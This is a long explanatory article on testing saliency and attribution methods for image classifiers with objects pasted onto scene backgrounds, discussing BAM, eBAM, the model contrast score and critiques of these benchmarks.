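# Testing saliency methods with objects pasted onto scene backgrounds

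## Saliency maps and composite images

An image classifier scores a picture against each label on a fixed list and predicts the label with the highest score. Suppose a classifier predicts "waterbird" for a photograph of a duck on a lake. To find out why, a researcher can use a saliency method, which draws a heatmap over the photograph. The heatmap is meant to be bright where the pixels mattered to the prediction and dark where they did not. If the duck is bright and the lake is dark, the model appears to have recognised the duck.

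The heatmap alone cannot show whether the model relied on the duck. Ducks in photographs usually sit on water, so a model could learn to predict "waterbird" from ripples and blue pixels and still be right most of the time. An accurate heatmap for that model would be bright on the lake. But if the procedure tends to brighten anything with sharp edges, it will highlight the duck even for this model, and the researcher will see the same heatmap whether the model relied on the duck or the water. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) cites evidence for this concern from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who randomised a trained network's weights and found that some procedures still produced visually identical heatmaps.

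A saliency map that highlights a lake in the background would be hard to interpret, since either the model or the saliency method could be at fault. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving method. One of their heatmaps of a cabbage butterfly also highlights the leaf, but they did not count this as an error because the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction.

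Human judgement does not help much here and may do harm. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) had no ground truth, so it judged heatmaps partly by "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. A heatmap that correctly showed a model's use of the lake would fail that standard. The pointing game, a common automatic test, has a similar weakness. It counts a hit when the brightest pixel lies on the labelled object, but *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) notes that a low score may mean either that the saliency method missed the important region or that the model never learned the object.

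The heatmap is called a saliency map. It gives each pixel a score intended to measure how much that pixel mattered to the model's output. Some papers call it an attribution map or a sensitivity map. A saliency method is a procedure that produces saliency maps.

### How the methods compute a map

Let $x$ be the image, a list of pixel values $x_i$, and let $S_c(x)$ be the model's score for class $c$. Li and colleagues sort saliency methods into two groups. Backpropagation methods start from the score and work backward through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels or an intermediate layer. Perturbation methods alter the image and record how the score changes, so they don't need access to the network's internals.

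Gradient is the oldest backpropagation method covered here. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The saliency of a pixel is the size of the derivative, $|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. For colour images, they take the largest value over the three colour channels. They use derivatives because, near any one image, a complicated score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixels, with the derivatives as the weights.

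Gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart, and their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the map over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x+z_j), \qquad z_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $M_c$ is the gradient map. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that more than about 50 copies changed little.

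Gradient x Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this product is what the pixel adds to the score. But a pixel with value 0 always gets a saliency of 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

Gradient and Gradient x Input can rank the same pixels in opposite orders, even when the model is fully known. An invented model has only two inputs, one bird pixel and one water pixel, and its score is 3 × bird + 1 × water. If the bird pixel is dark (0.2) and the water pixel is bright (0.9), Gradient gives 3 to the bird and 1 to the water, while Gradient x Input gives 0.6 to the bird and 0.9 to the water. They disagree because Gradient measures the effect of a small change in a pixel, while Gradient x Input measures the pixel's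 contribution relative to black. Any test of whether a method ranks object and background correctly therefore needs a definition of importance first.

Gradients also fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, so Gradient assigns no importance to the only input there is. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, to the actual image:

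$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise of the function. In general, the saliencies sum to the score at the image minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. Completeness doesn't guarantee that each pixel gets its fair share of that total. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, black pixels again get zero saliency when the baseline is black.

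Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) let the backward signal through such a unit only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the returning signal is positive. The resulting images are much sharper than plain gradients but, as the paper notes, are no longer true gradients of anything.

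Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the period, contain layers of feature maps, which are coarse grids recording where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, give each a weight $\alpha_k$ equal to the average derivative of the class score over that grid, and compute

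$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The ReLU keeps only places with positive evidence for the class. The map has the same resolution as the grid, which Li and colleagues report as 7 by 7 cells for ResNet50. On an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so brightness at the edge of a duck will spill onto the lake.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation. The method sends a fixed amount of signal down from the class unit. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to activation times weight, and inputs with negative weights get nothing. Two inputs with products of 3 and 1, for example, would get three quarters and one quarter. The contrastive step repeats this for an artificial "not this class" unit, which has the class unit's weights with their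 signs reversed, then subtracts the second map from the first and keeps the positive part. In one of the paper's images, the first map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra, and the subtraction made the elephant stand out much more clearly.

Of the two perturbation methods, Occlusion is the simpler. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). A blank square moves across the image, the experimenter records how far the class score falls at each position, and a pixel's saliency is the average fall over the squares that covered it. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues presented in *RISE* (2018), replaces the square with many random masks, each of which hides scattered patches of the image. Ignoring the masks' soft edges, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) reduces the method to one line: the saliency of pixel $i$ is the mean score over all masks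 that leave pixel $i$ visible,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,S_c(x\odot M)\mid M_i=1\,],$$

where $M$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Both methods test the model's behaviour directly, but this may not solve the duck problem, because a photograph with a blank square or random holes in it resembles nothing in the training data. The score may then fall as much because the picture is strange as because the duck is missing. Li and colleagues suspect that this effect explains some of the weaker results of RISE and Occlusion.

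### Scoring a concept or a region

A saliency map describes one image, while TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) gives a single number for a concept's effect on one class, measured at one layer of a model across many images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) train a linear classifier to separate the layer's responses to photographs of a concept, such as "water", from its responses to random photographs. The concept vector, $v$, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They then check, for each image of a class such as "waterbird", whether moving the layer's activations slightly along $v$ would raise the class score, that is, whether the derivative in that direction is positive. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it is positive, so 80 out of 100 waterbird photographs would give a score of 0.8.

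Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs and reject concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. Since only the sign of the derivative counts, a concept that raises the class output only trivially for every image still scores 1.0. A TCAV score can indicate that water matters to the class, but it does not show where the water is in a picture.

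To compare a saliency map with a statement like "the model relied on the bird", one needs a number for the bird as a whole. Yang and Kim use the mean saliency of the pixels in the region, here called region attribution:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, e_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mask value $m_i$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. For example, if the bird covers four pixels of a 16-pixel map, with saliencies 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, its region attribution is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. Because region attribution is the mean saliency, a region does not score higher just for having more pixels. If the 12 background pixels average 0.25, the background's region attribution is 0.25, lower than the bird's, although its summed saliency (3.0) is larger than the bird's (2.4).

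The steps used to convert a raw map to a scale from 0 to 1 affect the result. Yang and Kim average over the colour channels for some methods, keep only positive values, cap the map at its 99th percentile and then rescale. They use the cap because a few pixels often have very large values. If one pixel has a value of 50 and all others are below 5, rescaling without a cap puts the others below 0.1, and the map looks almost black.

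Keeping only positive values is more debatable. Yang and Kim do so because they are looking for unimportant features that receive too much saliency. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They explained that the derivatives for a dark ball on a bright background are negative, since making the ball brighter would lower the score. The same would be true of a dark duck on a bright lake, so keeping only positive values would set its pixels to zero, while absolute values would count them in full. Results labelled "Gradient" in two papers can therefore come from different calculations.

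### What pasting adds

The researcher still can't tell from this whether 0.6 is the right value for the duck. Checking it requires evidence about the model from outside the saliency map, and ordinary photographs are a poor source because the duck and the lake nearly always appear together.

A composite image is made by cutting an object out of one picture and pasting it onto a background from another. The experimenter can put the same duck on a lake, in a forest and in a bedroom, and can put a dog on the same lake. If the score for "waterbird" drops sharply when the duck moves from lake to forest, the change of background caused the drop, since the duck's pixels are the same. A model's context reliance is the degree to which its prediction depends on the background. The experimenter can measure it from the model's scores alone, before drawing any saliency map, and then check whether the maps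 are consistent with it.

Pasting also gives the exact mask of the object, because the mask is the set of pasted pixels. In an ordinary photograph, someone has to mark the object by hand, often with a rectangle that includes much of the background. The composite's mask is exact only about position, and the pasted pixels may not show a recognisable object. When Li and colleagues cut objects out of COCO, a large set of photographs with outlined objects, they had to filter out many small scraps with no recognisable content.

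Composite images are artificial too, but the experimenter can train the model on them, as Yang and Kim do, so that the test images resemble the training images. Images with random holes lack this resemblance if the model was trained only on whole images. If a model is trained on ordinary photographs and tested on composites, the resemblance is somewhere in between.

Most of the evidence below comes from three sets of composite images, which differ in how the background relates to the label. Yang and Kim's BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods) places every object class on every kind of scene equally often, so object and background are independent. ImageNet-9 groups photographs from ImageNet into nine broad classes, and the experimenter swaps their backgrounds at test time. In Waterbirds, the background is correlated with the label in the training data, where most waterbirds appear on water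 and most landbirds on land.

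## Knowing which model relies on the object more

Nobody knows the correct attribution for the region of a pasted dog, so Yang and Kim train two classifiers such that one relies heavily on the same dog that the other hardly uses. They know which classifier relies on the dog more, though not how much either does, so a saliency method is wrong if its maps reverse that order. Knowing a feature's relative importance means knowing that it matters more to one model than to another, or more in one input than in another, without knowing how much it matters in either.

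### The images and the two classifiers

BAM contains 100,000 composite images. The objects come from ten COCO classes and the backgrounds from ten classes of MiniPlaces, a collection of scene photographs that includes bedrooms and bamboo forests. Objects and scenes are evenly paired, so each of the 100 combinations has about 1,000 images. Yang and Kim scale the object to between a third and a half of the scene image and paste it at a random position. If those fractions refer to height and width, the box around the object covers between a ninth and a quarter of the image.

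Each image has an object label and a scene label, so a picture of a dog pasted into a bedroom is labelled both "dog" and "bedroom". Yang and Kim train one classifier on the object labels and another on the scene labels, using the same images for both. Both classifiers are ResNet50 networks that start from weights learned on ImageNet, and all their layers are fine-tuned on BAM. Yang and Kim train on a random 90 per cent of the images and test on the rest.

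Because the design is balanced, the scene carries no information about the object label, so an object classifier that used only the scenery would be right about one time in ten. Any accuracy well above that must come from the pasted object or its outline. The design doesn't guarantee that the scene classifier ignores the object. A dog doesn't help distinguish a bedroom from a bamboo forest, but the network could still react to it, for instance by mistaking it for furniture, so the experimenter has to measure whether it does.

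### Removing one part at a time

Yang and Kim measure how much a model relies on the object by removing either the object or the scene. To remove the object, they use the original scene photograph, which shows the pixels that the object covered. To remove the scene, they fill everything outside the object with grey.

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
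| Scene greyed out, object kept | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Object removed, scene kept | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Chance is 10 per cent. The 95.5 figure comes from the revised paper, while an earlier version, titled *BIM*, gives 93.6. By either figure, the scene classifier does about as well without the objects as with them.

The two results near chance mainly confirm that the images are balanced. We learn little about the networks from them, since the balanced design would limit any classifier to about 10 per cent once the part that determines its label is gone. The scores of 93.1 and 95.5 per cent are more informative, because they show that each classifier can do without the part it was supposed to ignore.

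Many individual changes could cancel out and leave the average unchanged, so Yang and Kim also count how many correct predictions stay correct after the removal. In *BIM*, the share is 98.4 per cent for the object classifier and 98.3 per cent for the scene classifier. They also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the output probability distributions are before and after removal. For the scene classifier, the median divergence is $7.7\times10^{-8}$ when the prediction stays the same and 1.0 when it changes.

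A confident network can produce a divergence this small even when the object noticeably changes its scores. Suppose there are only two classes, and the correct one's score is 18 points higher. The wrong class then has a probability of about $e^{-18}$, or $1.5\times10^{-8}$. If adding or removing a dog reduces the lead from 18 to 16, the probability of the wrong class rises to about $1.1\times10^{-7}$, and the divergence is only about $7\times10^{-8}$. Yang and Kim compute their gradient maps from the score, not the probability. Some saliency on the dog could therefore be correct for the scene classifier, even though the dog almost never changes its prediction.

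### What removal uncovers

Taking the dog out of a bedroom also puts back the part of the bedroom that the dog was hiding. The change in accuracy is the net result of both:

$$\text{drop} = \text{loss from removing the object} - \text{gain from uncovering the scene}.$$

If a classifier loses 5 points without the dog and gains 5 from the extra scenery, the measured drop is zero, and the dog looks unimportant when it isn't. The scene classifier's rise from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent may come partly from such a gain. The object would then be an obstacle for the scene classifier rather than evidence for a class, though it could influence the score either way.

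The alternatives also have drawbacks. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) measures how far models depend on context by deleting objects from photographs and filling the gaps with a second network. The filled-in pixels are guesses, and the method struggles with large objects, so the study removes only objects that cover less than 30 per cent of the image. BAM doesn't need to guess because it has the original scene. A cleaner check would replace the dog with another of the ten objects, cut to the same outline and pasted in the same place, so that the same scenery stays hidden. Any difference in accuracy would then come only from the change of object.

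Removing an object is still a common way to test how much a model relies on it. *OCCAM* (2026), which explains classifiers through the objects in a picture, removes an object and treats the fall in the predicted class's score as the object's causal contribution. This fall measures the effect of replacing the object with whatever fills the space, so a different filling can give a different number.

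The problem hardly matters for BAM's two extreme classifiers. Without the object, the object classifier's accuracy falls by more than 80 points and the scene classifier's does not fall by even one, so no plausible gain from uncovered scenery could reverse their order. The problem matters more for smaller differences, which Yang and Kim's second experiment depends on.

### A dog in one class, then in all ten

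In BAM, a common feature is a pasted object that appears in all images of one or more classes. Its commonality, $k$, is the share of classes in which it appears. Yang and Kim train ten more scene classifiers with a dog as the common feature. For $k=0.1$, they paste dogs only into the bamboo forest images. For $k=0.2$, they add dogs to a second class, and so on until every class has them at $k=1.0$. The classes without dogs have no pasted object, according to the *BAM* software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

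The dog should matter less as $k$ grows. At $k=0.1$ it identifies the bamboo forest outright. At $k=0.5$ it only rules out five of the ten classes, and at $k=1.0$ it rules out none. Yang and Kim check this by testing each classifier on bamboo forest images with and without the dog. The values on either side of the main change, and at both ends of the range, are these:

| $k$ | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop (points) |
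|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

The classifiers at the other values of $k$ fall into the same two groups. The drop is between 14 and 21 points up to 0.6 and about zero from 0.7 onwards. Yang and Kim describe a general decrease in importance, but the drop changes mainly in one step between 0.6 and 0.7. It doesn't decline steadily within the first group, where it is slightly larger at 0.2 than at 0.1. The accuracies support the claim that the dog matters more at 0.3 than at 0.8, but not a ranking of all ten classifiers. A saliency method that only separated the two groups would follow most of the trend.

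Sampling error is far too small to explain the step, at about 1.3 points for an accuracy near 78 per cent on 1,000 test images. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Yang and Kim trained only one classifier for each value of $k$. A second run might put the step at 0.5 or 0.8, or smooth it out.

The scenes themselves may also explain the step. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used the same kind of composites and found that classifiers learn to ignore the pasted object if the two scene classes are easy to tell apart. They had to pick the most easily confused pair, "bathroom" and "shower", to get any effect. Perhaps another class looks much like the bamboo forest, and the network uses the dog to separate the two until that class receives dogs as well. If that class was the seventh on the list, the network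 would have had to learn the difference in scenery at $k=0.7$ and would no longer have needed the dog. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by adding the classes in another order and checking whether the step moves.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of how much the dog matters, because it reflects only the images on which the prediction changes. If removing the dog lowers the probability of "bamboo forest" from 0.99 to 0.60, the prediction is still correct and accuracy doesn't drop. The flat stretch from 0.7 onwards could therefore hide a decline that average probabilities would show.

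The removal check covers only one scene class, bamboo forest. The set that PyPI lists for comparing saliency methods across the ten classifiers has 200 images of a dog in a bedroom, labelled "bedroom", and the accuracies for bamboo forest do not show how much the dog matters in those images. Bedrooms may be easier to recognise than bamboo forests, or they may have been added late to the list of dog classes, in which case a dog would have been evidence against "bedroom" in the earlier classifiers. A user of the released set would have to repeat the removal check on bedrooms before treating $k$ as a scale of importance.

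### When a missing dog is evidence

At $k=0.1$, every bamboo forest in the training set has a dog and no other scene does. The network can learn that a dog indicates a bamboo forest, and also that the absence of a dog indicates some other scene. Removing the dog at test time then takes away evidence for the right answer and adds evidence against it. Some of the 19 lost points may come from this added evidence.

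*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to BAM. Its example is a set of images with a watermark at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other. A model can recognise the second class because the top edge is empty, and a saliency map that highlights the empty edge is then correct. A test that accepts only the visible watermark would count that map as an error. The paper proposes accepting saliency anywhere a mark could have appeared. That works for a watermark confined to a strip, but BAM's objects can land almost anywhere in the picture, so the accepted region would be nearly the whole image and almost any saliency map would pass.

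Zhou and colleagues object that strange images may be a problem for Yang and Kim's removal check, as they are for Occlusion and RISE. The ten classifiers offer some evidence against this. At $k=1.0$, every training scene contained a dog, yet the network loses only 2 points when the dog is removed. At $k=0.1$, the training data included nine classes of scenes without dogs, and the network loses 19 points. If strangeness were the main cause, the loss would probably be larger at $k=1.0$. The learned association with the dog, or with its absence, explains the pattern better.

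The simplest and most damaging objection to the intermediate classifiers comes from Zhou and colleagues, who point out that a model could rely on the background alone, however strongly the object correlates with the label. A dog that appears in every bamboo forest image is a useful clue, but the network can ignore it and use the bamboo. The values of $k$ therefore don't show how important the object is to a model until someone has checked the trained network. Yang and Kim checked and found that about four out of five bamboo forest images are still classified correctly without the dog, even at $k=0.1$.

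Zhou and colleagues construct a dataset on which a model must rely on a known feature to score well. They take photographs of two bird species and replace each label with the result of a coin flip, so that the bird no longer predicts the label. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred border, to every image with one of the two new labels. A model that ignores the artefact can expect only 50 per cent accuracy, so a model that scores 95 per cent must be using it. In general, if a share $r$ of the labels survives unchanged, no model can expect accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$ without using the artefact.

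Of the 100 networks they trained this way, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For networks this accurate, nearly all the saliency should lie in the region that the artefact can alter, but none of the five saliency methods they tested consistently placed it there. The best, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It put 69 per cent of its saliency in the region, which covered 40 per cent of the image on average.

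BAM's object classifier meets the same standard without any coin flips, because the balanced design makes the background useless for predicting the object. This doesn't guarantee that the classifier relies only on pixels inside the object's mask. If you cut a dog out of a bedroom image, the hole still has the shape of a dog, and Zhou and colleagues note that this contour alone can reveal the object. A saliency map that is bright just outside the dog's edge could therefore be correct.

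### Order, amount and ground truth

There is therefore firm support for saying which model relies on the object more when BAM compares the object classifier with the scene classifier. The object should get a higher region attribution in the object classifier, and BAM's model contrast score measures the difference. The design does not establish how large the difference should be. A method that gives the dog 0.6 in the object classifier and 0.5 in the scene classifier has the order right, and so does one that gives it 0.6 and 0.1. The second method is better only if we assume that the true gap is large and that the two methods' scales are comparable.

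The two classifiers also predict different things. For the same picture, one map explains the score for "dog" and the other explains the score for "bedroom", so a difference between the maps reflects the different labels as well as the different networks. BAM's ten classifiers with different $k$ avoid this problem because they all predict scenes, but their order by reliance on the object is less certain than that of the first two classifiers.

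The amount isn't entirely out of reach either. Goyal and colleagues, whose team included Been Kim of BAM, define the causal concept effect of an object as the average output when it is present minus the average output when it is absent, with everything else fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)].$$

$f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, $C$ records whether the object is present, and $do$ means that the experimenter sets $C$ by pasting the object or leaving it out. They trained classifiers to separate bathrooms from showers, with one object at a fixed size and position. When the object appeared in 60 per cent of bathrooms and 40 per cent of showers, it changed the average output by 0.13. The effect was 0.33 with 99 and 50 per cent, 0.60 with 95 and 5 per cent, and 0.69 with 99 and 1 per cent. The four classifiers do the same task but rely on the object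 to increasing degrees, which is what Yang and Kim wanted from $k$.

An effect of 0.69 still doesn't mean that the region attribution should be 0.69. The effect is a change in the model's output over many images, while the region attribution is an average of pixel scores that the experimenter has capped and rescaled. The causal effect can show that the object matters about five times as much to one classifier as to another, but not how bright the object's pixels should be in the saliency map for one image.

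That gap explains a disagreement over whether BAM has ground truth. Yang and Kim presented *BIM* as, to their knowledge, the first semi-natural image dataset with ground truth for evaluating interpretability methods. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) compare their toolkit with six others and mark BAM "No" for available ground truth. They prefer networks whose weights they set by hand, so they can calculate what each input contributes. Training doesn't determine these contributions, because networks that fit the same data equally well can work differently inside.

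By that standard the "No" is fair, since nobody can derive the correct saliency of a pixel from BAM. But Lee and colleagues apply a looser standard to their own two image sets, which place shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. They list a mask of the foreground as the ground truth, and they expect a good method applied to a well-trained model to favour the foreground. BAM also supplies masks, and it adds evidence, from removing parts of the image, about which part each classifier needs. For images, then, BAM's claim to ground truth is at least as good as the toolkit's.

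Yang and Kim replaced "with Ground Truth" in the title of *BIM* with "Relative Feature Importance" in the revised paper, and the new title describes the position more accurately than either verdict. BAM establishes which of the object and scene classifiers relies on the object more. It separates the ten classifiers in between into only two groups, and for only one scene class.

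## Comparing maps between two models: the model contrast score

If a saliency method is right about BAM's two main classifiers, its maps should be brighter on the pasted dog for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. The model contrast score (MCS) measures by how much. Yang and Kim take the images that the classifier labels correctly, calculate the object's region attribution in each, average the results to get $G$, and subtract one classifier's average from the other's:

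$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s).$$

Here $f_o$ is the object classifier and $f_s$ the scene classifier. If the average attribution over the dog is 0.5 in the object classifier's maps and 0.1 in the scene classifier's, the MCS is 0.4. A higher score is better. Yang and Kim leave out misclassified images so that the classifier's errors don't count against the saliency method.

A method that gave zero to every pixel of every image would perfectly pass a simpler test that used only the scene classifier. The dog is irrelevant to that classifier, so a good method should give it low values. The all-zero method has an MCS of 0, because it also gives the dog zero for the object classifier, which relies on the dog. An edge detector fails as well. If it gives the dog 0.6 for both classifiers, its MCS is also 0.

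The weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues also compares maps between two networks, but one of them no longer works. Yang and Kim describe their test as harder because both of BAM's classifiers work, so a saliency method has to detect a subtler difference.

Another reason they compared two models is that comparing the raw values of two methods could mislead, since a region attribution of 0.3 may be high for one method and low for another. Subtraction solves only part of this problem. It cancels any constant that a method adds to both classifiers' maps, but if one method's values are all ten times as large as another's, its MCS is ten times as large too.

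Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the problem, and it changes what MCS measures. Suppose the raw saliency on the dog is 2 for both classifiers, but the brightest pixel in the map is 4 for the object classifier and 20 for the scene classifier. After rescaling, the dog gets 0.5 and 0.1, so the MCS is 0.4 even though the raw values were equal. The score therefore depends partly on the scenery, which may be acceptable in a test of relative importance.

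### The 2019 results

Yang and Kim calculated MCS over 10,000 images for TCAV and six saliency methods: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient x Input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. In their example image, most of the maps changed in the right direction between the two classifiers, but Yang and Kim found it hard to rank the methods by eye. TCAV and Grad-CAM had the highest scores.

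Changing the size and position of the objects made little difference. Yang and Kim also repeated the calculation with a random mask in place of the object's mask. This check is useful because a method whose maps are brighter everywhere for the object classifier would get a positive MCS without having picked out the dog, but would get a similar score with the random mask.

TCAV doesn't produce a map, so its MCS is the TCAV score for "dog" in the object classifier minus the score in the scene classifier. Yang and Kim find the dog's concept vector from 100 images with a dog and 100 scenes without one. If moving along that vector raised the class score for every image in the object classifier and for half of the images in the scene classifier, the MCS would be 0.5. TCAV's MCS is a difference between two shares of images, while Grad-CAM's is a difference in brightness, so a higher number for TCAV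 doesn't mean that TCAV distinguishes the two classifiers better.

The way Yang and Kim choose layers may also distort the TCAV result. They compute the score at several layers, discard the layers that fail a significance test and average the rest. In a scene classifier that ignores dogs, most layers should fail, so the average would come only from the few layers where the dog seemed to matter.

With random concept vectors instead of the dog's, the difference between the classifiers was −0.3. There is no obvious reason for random directions to favour one classifier, so the result suggests that chance, or some general difference between the networks, can shift TCAV's MCS by a few tenths.

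### Ten classifiers and one step

Yang and Kim also used MCS on the ten scene classifiers with different commonality. They subtracted the dog's average region attribution at $k=1.0$ from its average at each other value of $k$, and compared the resulting series with the drop in accuracy when they removed the dog. TCAV had the highest correlation with the accuracy drop, closely followed by Grad-CAM. The other methods changed much less across the ten classifiers. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible at every $k$.

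The accuracy drop is a poor target for a correlation, because it is large up to $k=0.6$ and near zero from 0.7 onwards. Suppose, for simplicity, that it were exactly 18 points for the first six classifiers and 0 for the other four. A crude method that gave the dog one value in the first group and another in the second would have a perfect correlation of 1. A method whose attribution fell by the same amount at each step from 0.1 to 1.0, as the idea behind commonality would suggest, would have a correlation of only about 0.85.

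Ten classifiers are also too few to separate methods whose correlations are close. With ten points, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.85 is about 0.47 to 0.96. The formula for that interval fits step-shaped data badly, and comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because all the methods use the same ten classifiers. Even so, TCAV's narrow lead over Grad-CAM is weak evidence of a real difference.

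The series can show that a method separates the two groups. If a method ordered the ten classifiers at random, the first six would all rank above the last four with probability 1/210. A method that ranks them this way therefore very likely responds to whatever changed between $k=0.6$ and $k=0.7$.

The correlation doesn't measure how much the attribution changes. A method whose attribution for the dog fell from 0.501 to 0.500 between the groups would correlate perfectly with the simplified target, but the difference would be invisible in a heatmap. Yang and Kim's observation that most methods changed little is therefore at least as informative as the correlations.

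The choice of images also raises doubt. If Yang and Kim used the released bedroom pictures for this series, they compared the dog's brightness in bedrooms with its importance in bamboo forests.

### A larger set, and a problem of scale

Li and colleagues thought that ten objects and ten scenes might be too few to generalise from, so they built a larger set called eBAM. They started with all 80 object classes in COCO and 100 scene classes from MiniPlaces. To remove unrecognisable scraps, they placed each cut-out on a black background, ran an object detector on it, and kept it only if the detector predicted the right class with more than 50 per cent confidence. They then dropped every object class with fewer than 500 examples, which left 53.

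They also ran the detector on the scenes and discarded any in which it detected an object with high confidence, because a scene could already contain an object such as a dog. All 100 scene classes remained. The resulting dataset has 5,300 object-scene combinations, with 2,646,328 training images and 378,830 validation images, or nearly 500 training images per combination.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet50 and the older VGG16 networks on these images. They tested only backpropagation methods, because Occlusion and RISE would have taken too long on so many images. They don't report a removal check like Yang and Kim's, so only the balanced design supports the assumption that eBAM's scene classifiers ignore the objects.

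The table below gives Li and colleagues' results. The "Object" and "Scene" columns show the pasted object's average region attribution in the object classifier and the scene classifier. The quotient, which they do not report, is the "Object" value divided by the "Scene" value. The last column shows the model contrast ratio (MCR), their alternative to MCS.

| Network | Method | Object | Scene | MCS | Quotient | MCR |
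|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 | 0.310 |
| ResNet50 | Guided Backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.9 | 0.301 |
| ResNet50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.6 | 0.285 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 | 0.205 |
| ResNet50 | Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 11.7 | 0.653 |
| VGG16 | Gradient | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 5.8 | 0.666 |
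| VGG16 | Guided Backpropagation | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 6.7 | 0.630 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 2.5 | 0.633 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.436 | 0.114 | 0.320 | 3.8 | 0.693 |
| VGG16 | Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 0.261 | 0.030 | 0.231 | 8.7 | 0.774 |

Every method passes the basic test on both networks, because the object is always brighter for the object classifier. The methods differ in how much brighter it is, and their ranking depends on how one measures the difference.

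On ResNet50, Grad-CAM gives the object a brightness of 0.754 in the object classifier's map and 0.261 in the scene classifier's. Gradient gives it 0.090 and 0.019. Grad-CAM's contrast is about seven times as large as Gradient's if we subtract the second value from the first (0.492 against 0.071). Gradient has the larger contrast if we divide instead, since its object is 4.7 times as bright in the object classifier's map as in the scene classifier's, compared with 2.9 times for Grad-CAM.

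Grad-CAM also gives more saliency to an object that the scene classifier should ignore (0.261) than Gradient gives to the object that the object classifier needs (0.090). Yang and Kim warned about this mismatch of scales, and MCS doesn't correct for it. Li and colleagues call Grad-CAM's high MCS "unfair" for the same reason.

The gap in scale comes largely from the texture of the maps. A Gradient map is speckled. If a tenth of the dog's pixels have a saliency of 0.9 and the others have 0, the dog's region attribution is 0.09, even if every bright pixel in the map lies on the dog. A Grad-CAM map is a smooth blob, so when it covers the dog, nearly all the dog's pixels are bright. Blurring a Gradient map and rescaling it to 0–1 would probably raise its MCS a good deal without adding any information about the model.

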